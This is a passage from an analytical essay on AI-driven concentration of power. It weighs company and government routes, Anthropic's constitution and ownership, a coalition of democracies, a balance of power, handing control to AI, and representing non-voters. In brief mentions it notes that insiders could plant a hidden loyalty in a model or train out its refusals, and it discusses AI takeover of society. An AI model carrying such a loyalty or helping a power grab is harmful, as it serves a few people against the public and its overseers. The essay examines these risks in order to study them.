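Other personal estimates are much higher. *Concentration risk is probably more important than alignment* (2026), a forum post, gives a chance of more than 50% that current trends lead by default to stable autocracy. The two estimates are for different outcomes, since an autocracy could have more than 25 people in charge, or cover only part of the world. They show little agreement on even the rough size of the risk.

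The ranking of the routes is probably more reliable than the total, because the ranking depends on an argument that others can examine. A company's main obstacle is its own government, which could notice its growing power and step in. Companies are also currently small compared with states. According to 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*, no company earns even 1% of the world's income, while the United States earns about a quarter.

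But a government has to notice that it needs to act. On 29 September 2026 the heads of the largest AI companies signed a "morally binding" commitment at the White House. According to *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026), the document leaves audits to the companies' own boards and names no public authority to receive reports or impose penalties. The government could still pass laws or send in troops, but it might learn too late that it needed to. Cotra adds that governments may come to depend on AI for defence. A government whose army ran on one company's systems would be poorly placed to threaten that company.

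The obstacle disappears if the government and the company work together. A head of government could supply legal cover and protection from regulators, and the company could supply AI that doesn't refuse orders. This is one reason to take nonplus's second large route seriously even in a country with strong courts, because courts rely on officials to enforce their rulings.

An AI company and a government may fight over who decides how the AI is used. Stead and Hobbs, in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, call Anthropic's recent dispute with the US Department of War a warning shot. Such disputes are hard to resolve well. If a company can forbid the military to use its AI in certain ways, unelected people are making decisions about war. If it can't, the head of government gets AI with fewer limits.

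Control by one state need not mean control by one person, because a country could dominate the world and still divide power at home among a legislature, courts and voters. Even then, most people affected would have no say. If the country were the United States, even a perfect democracy would give a vote to only about 4% of the world's population. That democracy would also have to survive a period in which its leader had more to gain from ending it than any previous leader.

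### Anthropic's constitution and its shares

Companies can provide some protection themselves, because they decide what their systems will refuse to do. In January 2026 Anthropic published a new constitution, which it uses to train its general-access Claude models. Under it, Claude must not help any person or group seize extreme and illegitimate power, even if Anthropic asks. Anthropic's reasoning is that power grabs have needed many people's cooperation in the past, and that Claude should refuse to cooperate, as a soldier or an official might.

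When its aims conflict, however, Claude should generally put safety first, which here means not undermining appropriate human oversight. Anthropic's reason is that current models may be mistaken or have flawed values without anyone realising. That is a good reason, but a model that doesn't resist correction won't resist bad correction either. Leaders who wanted a more obedient Claude could try to train the refusal out of it. Whether that counted as "appropriate" oversight would depend on whether people inside the company were willing to object. The constitution also covers only the general-access models, and Anthropic can rewrite it.

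The company's ownership raises the question of who those people would answer to. Fortune described the arrangement in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026), after Anthropic filed to go public in October. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees may not directly hold the company's stock, elects a majority of the board. On almost everything else, the seven co-founders have 50.1% of the vote through a single share held by their holding company. Each founder has pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which they can do without losing that vote. The founders' 50.1% vote ends once the holding company has had fewer than three of them in it for 90 days.

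This arrangement protects Anthropic from shareholders who might want faster profits at the expense of safety, but it also prevents outside shareholders from removing founders who misuse their position. The trust can act as a check because it could replace most of the directors, though an amendment could change the trust's own powers. Seven founders would also fall well within nonplus's limit of 25 people. The public therefore has to rely largely on the founders' character and on the trustees, and neither group answers to voters. None of this shows that the founders would misuse their power.

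Formal votes may matter less than access to the model. An engineer who could copy the model's weights or plant a hidden loyalty in it might have more power over the future than a shareholder with a billion dollars of stock.

### A temporary coalition of democracies

Forethought's *AGI and World Government* considers what should happen if the first project to build AGI turns into a world government. It favours a project run by several democratic governments under a temporary agreement. Forethought holds this view weakly, and argues only that the prospect of world government makes these features more desirable.

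By default, a private project would align its AI to the chief executive or to the company's system of governance. The chief executive might outwit the board, collude with it or ignore it. Governments have more experience than companies in restraining political power, and a better claim to hold it. Several governments would be safer than one because the others could oppose any that became authoritarian.

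Forethought's case for leaving out non-democracies is more contentious. Its practical argument is that the United States would probably refuse to join a global democracy and might build AGI alone. Forethought also cites a survey of 24 countries in which 64% of respondents approved of government by a strong leader or by the military, compared with 31% in the countries most likely to join the coalition.

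Another argument is that a coalition of rich democracies would already include most of humanity's moral diversity. Going from one ruler to 100 million represented people is an increase of eight powers of ten, while going from hundreds of millions to all 8 billion adds only about one more. On this way of counting, though, replacing one dictator with a committee of ten achieves as much as extending the vote from 800 million people to everyone. The first few million voters may bring in most of the important moral views, but the coalition's members would not be a random sample of humanity, and views that are common elsewhere might be missing or too rare to count.

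Democracies can also stop being democratic. According to the Carnegie Endowment's *AI and Democracy* (2026), the world now has 91 autocracies and 88 democracies, and almost 40% of people live in countries that are becoming more autocratic. A coalition that expected to last decades would need a rule for members that stopped being democratic, and the largest member would have a strong interest in how strict that rule was.

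Forethought proposes giving countries fixed shares of the vote that differ in size. If every person had one vote, a country could seize power by increasing its population, perhaps with digital citizens. If two countries started with equal populations and one doubled its number of citizens every month, it would have 99.9% of the votes after ten months. Giving every country one vote would mean that about 100 small countries each had at least 100 times as much voting power per person as the United States.

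Vote shares would determine which members could pass decisions and which could only block them. Suppose the United States had 40% of the votes, five other members had 12% each, and decisions needed two thirds. The United States would need three partners to pass anything, and the other five together could pass nothing without it. This might be enough to get the United States to agree, and would prevent it from ruling by decree, but it would also give the US president a permanent veto. Forethought admits that fixed vote shares could become very disproportionate as populations changed.

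The agreement would expire after a set number of years, and members would negotiate a new one with help from AI. Forethought's model is Intelsat, the international satellite organisation, which began under interim agreements in 1964. The United States started with a majority of the votes and gave it up under the permanent agreements that took effect in 1973. The precedent is encouraging, but America needed other countries as partners and customers, and a coalition with a decisive strategic advantage might not need anyone. Rome's dictators traditionally held office for no more than six months, but Julius Caesar got a term of ten years in 46 BCE and a term for life two years later.

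The founders could build the expiry date into their AI systems, so that the systems stopped obeying the old council when its term ended. Somebody would still have to specify whom the systems should obey if the members failed to agree on a replacement. Any default would suit some members better than others, and those it suited best would have a reason to make the talks fail.

Countries outside the coalition might steal its models or attack its data centres to prevent a world government that excluded them. Forethought therefore wants them to receive large benefits and credible assurances that the coalition will respect their sovereignty. The benefits are easier to provide than the assurances, which are hard to make credible when the coalition would soon be strong enough to break them without consequences.

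### Dividing power instead

Another approach is to prevent anyone from having that kind of control. Dean Ball, who leads the Strategic Futures team at OpenAI, argued for this in 2026 in the first post on the team's blog, where he writes in a personal capacity. Like Kulveit and colleagues, he worries that governments will stop needing people's work and taxes, which might leave people with a vote but no bargaining power. He doubts that written guarantees about AI could hold back ambitious rulers, just as James Madison, one of the framers of the American constitution, doubted that "parchment barriers" could.

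Ball wants a balance of power in which no one actor, or small set of actors, can dominate the rest. He compares it to a solar system, where bodies of very different sizes hold one another in orbit. He doesn't want to spread power as widely as possible, because any malicious individual could then easily harm thousands or millions of people. He argues that collective action against serious risks should be as narrow as possible, and that people should be able to trace an AI system's high-stakes actions to a responsible person or organisation. He also wants people to be free to use AI anonymously in many settings, and he accepts that his principles are in tension with each other.

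The comparison with a solar system leaves out growth. Planets stay roughly the same size, but a company or country that gets ahead in AI may use its lead to get further ahead, so a balance that worked one year might fail the next. Somebody would have to keep adjusting it, and whoever had the power to do that would need watching too. A lasting balance would also preserve competition, and with it the risk that competition takes the world somewhere nobody chose. Ball's proposal accepts more of that risk to reduce the danger of a bad ruler, which is a good trade for people who think most possible rulers would be bad.

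AI might improve the public's position in such a balance in some ways. *AI and democracy* (Page, 2026) suggests that citizens could use AI to check politicians' claims against the evidence and their earlier statements, which now takes time and expertise. Page's bad scenario resembles the constant surveillance in Orwell's *1984*. The same ability to read and compare huge numbers of statements would help citizens check politicians and help officials watch citizens, so a lot depends on which group has the better systems.

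Better-informed voters still need some way to make officials obey them. *Extreme power concentration: a map and research directions* notes that democracies prevent coups through legitimacy, professional norms and the number of people who can say no, all of which depend on a plotter needing many people's help. It suggests keeping people essential in the institutions that matter most. A country could, for example, require human crews for its most powerful weapons. The rule would make the weapons more expensive and slower, and a government would be tempted to drop it as soon as a rival did without one.

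### Handing control to a benevolent AI

Some conclude that if every group of people is dangerous, a well-meaning AI should rule instead. Critics call this handoverism. In *Being Against Handoverism*, Mowshowitz quotes the writer Ruxandra Teslo, who objects that handing over control reverses Silicon Valley's founding myth. For the first time, she says, "the stated goal of tech is to reduce human agency." She also describes helplessness among people who build AI, some of whom want an outside force to stop them because they feel unable to stop on their own.

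Teslo's objection would apply even if the AI ruled well. People would be healthy, safe and rich, but they would no longer decide anything important. A defender could answer that people already hand decisions to pilots, judges and central banks, but other people can take that authority back and can usually judge the results. People might be unable to do either with a superintelligence. If its idea of a good life were slightly wrong, they would have given up their means of correcting it.

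Few people in the industry openly defend handing control to AI. Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, denies that this is the plan. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reports that Alexandr Wang, now Meta's chief AI officer, wrote in November that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI. Boaz Barak of OpenAI wants people to stay in charge by using trusted AI to monitor other AI systems.

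Mowshowitz also opposes a handover, but thinks every alternative he knows of is worse or unstable, except not building superintelligence. One reason for the instability, according to an OpenAI employee who writes as roon, is that organisations that have given more of themselves over to AI have done better, whatever their original goals. This makes a handover harder to avoid than to oppose in principle. If roon is right, people who want to keep control need a rule that also binds their competitors.

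### Animals, future people and digital minds

All the proposals so far concern which people would rule. Forethought points out that neither a coalition of democracies nor a global democracy would represent most beings whose interests matter, since most of them are animals, digital minds or beings who don't exist yet. It uses this to argue that a global democracy would be little better than a coalition. That seems a poor reason to leave out billions of living people who could vote, though it suggests that both systems need something besides votes.

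One option is to appoint guardians. In 2017 New Zealand made the Whanganui River a legal person, with one guardian chosen by the government and one by the Māori groups connected to it. A guardian for animals would have to decide what was good for them, and their interests conflict. New Zealand aims to wipe out its rats, stoats and possums by 2050 to protect native birds. A guardian of species would support this, while a guardian of individual animals might object to killing millions of them. In a world with one ruler, the choice between these two guardians could decide what happens to most wild animals.

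People not yet born can't choose who represents them, and living people can dismiss whoever does. Israel's parliament created a commissioner for future generations in 2001 and let the post lapse after one five-year term. A permanent post with a veto would be stronger, but it would give great power to one more unelected person, and nobody could show that this person had misread what future generations want.

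Digital minds might be able to speak for themselves, but giving each one a vote would let whoever could make the most copies win every election. Without votes, billions of conscious beings might have no protection from their owners. Nobody knows whether AI systems are or could be conscious, and whoever has control will have an interest in the answer. A ruler who can design minds can also decide which of them will ever have a claim to be heard. According to Mowshowitz, in *AI #197*, a paper from the Center for AI Safety proposes "neutralization" of AI systems, to remove any grounds for claiming that they deserve rights. Mowshowitz thinks it would be far better not to build such systems, and that trying to engineer the relevant traits away would damage alignment and set AI and people against each other.

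### Fixing an outcome or fixing a procedure

Whoever held control could use it to fix an outcome, such as a certain mix of forests, cities and species, or a decision-making procedure that later generations could use to change course. The choice matters most to those without a vote, because a procedure gives them a chance of being included later.

Suppose the founders have a 10% chance of choosing a bad policy, which would stay bad for ever if they made it permanent. Now suppose that a council instead reviews the policy once a century. It corrects a bad policy half the time and replaces a good policy with a bad one 1% of the time. In the long run, the policy would be bad in about 2% of centuries. But if the council replaced a good policy with a bad one 10% of the time, the policy would be bad in about 17% of centuries, and the founders would have done better to make their first choice permanent.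 Revision helps only when later decision-makers are much more likely to correct a bad policy than to abandon a good one. It also helps less when the harm is permanent, as when a species dies out.

People can also use a procedure to abolish it. In March 1933 the German parliament voted to let Hitler's government make laws without it. The vote reached the two-thirds majority that the constitution required, with Communist members under arrest or in hiding. If reviews were held once a century and each had a 0.1% chance of ending in a vote to hold no more, they would have about a 37% chance of continuing for 1,000 centuries. Germany's present constitution forbids some amendments, including any that would abolish democracy. So a procedure meant to last needs a few fixed rules to protect it, and its founders could be wrong about those rules too.

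A ruler could combine the two by banning only irreversible harm, such as causing extinctions or abolishing elections, and leaving everything else open. People would still argue over what counts as irreversible, but a mistake about that would usually do less harm than a mistake about the best possible future.

The ability to revise is more valuable under a singleton because, as Bostrom pointed out, a bad one has no better-run neighbour to correct it. East Germany had such a neighbour, and about 3 million people left the country before its government closed the border in Berlin in 1961. When Hungary opened its border in 1989, tens of thousands more left for the West, and the East German regime fell within months. Under a bad singleton, any correction would have to come from people or AI systems inside it that the ruler had allowed to disagree. A cautious singleton could let some regions govern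 themselves, so that its subjects could compare them and move. It would have to leave those regions alone for as long as it ruled, even if they were plainly better places to live.
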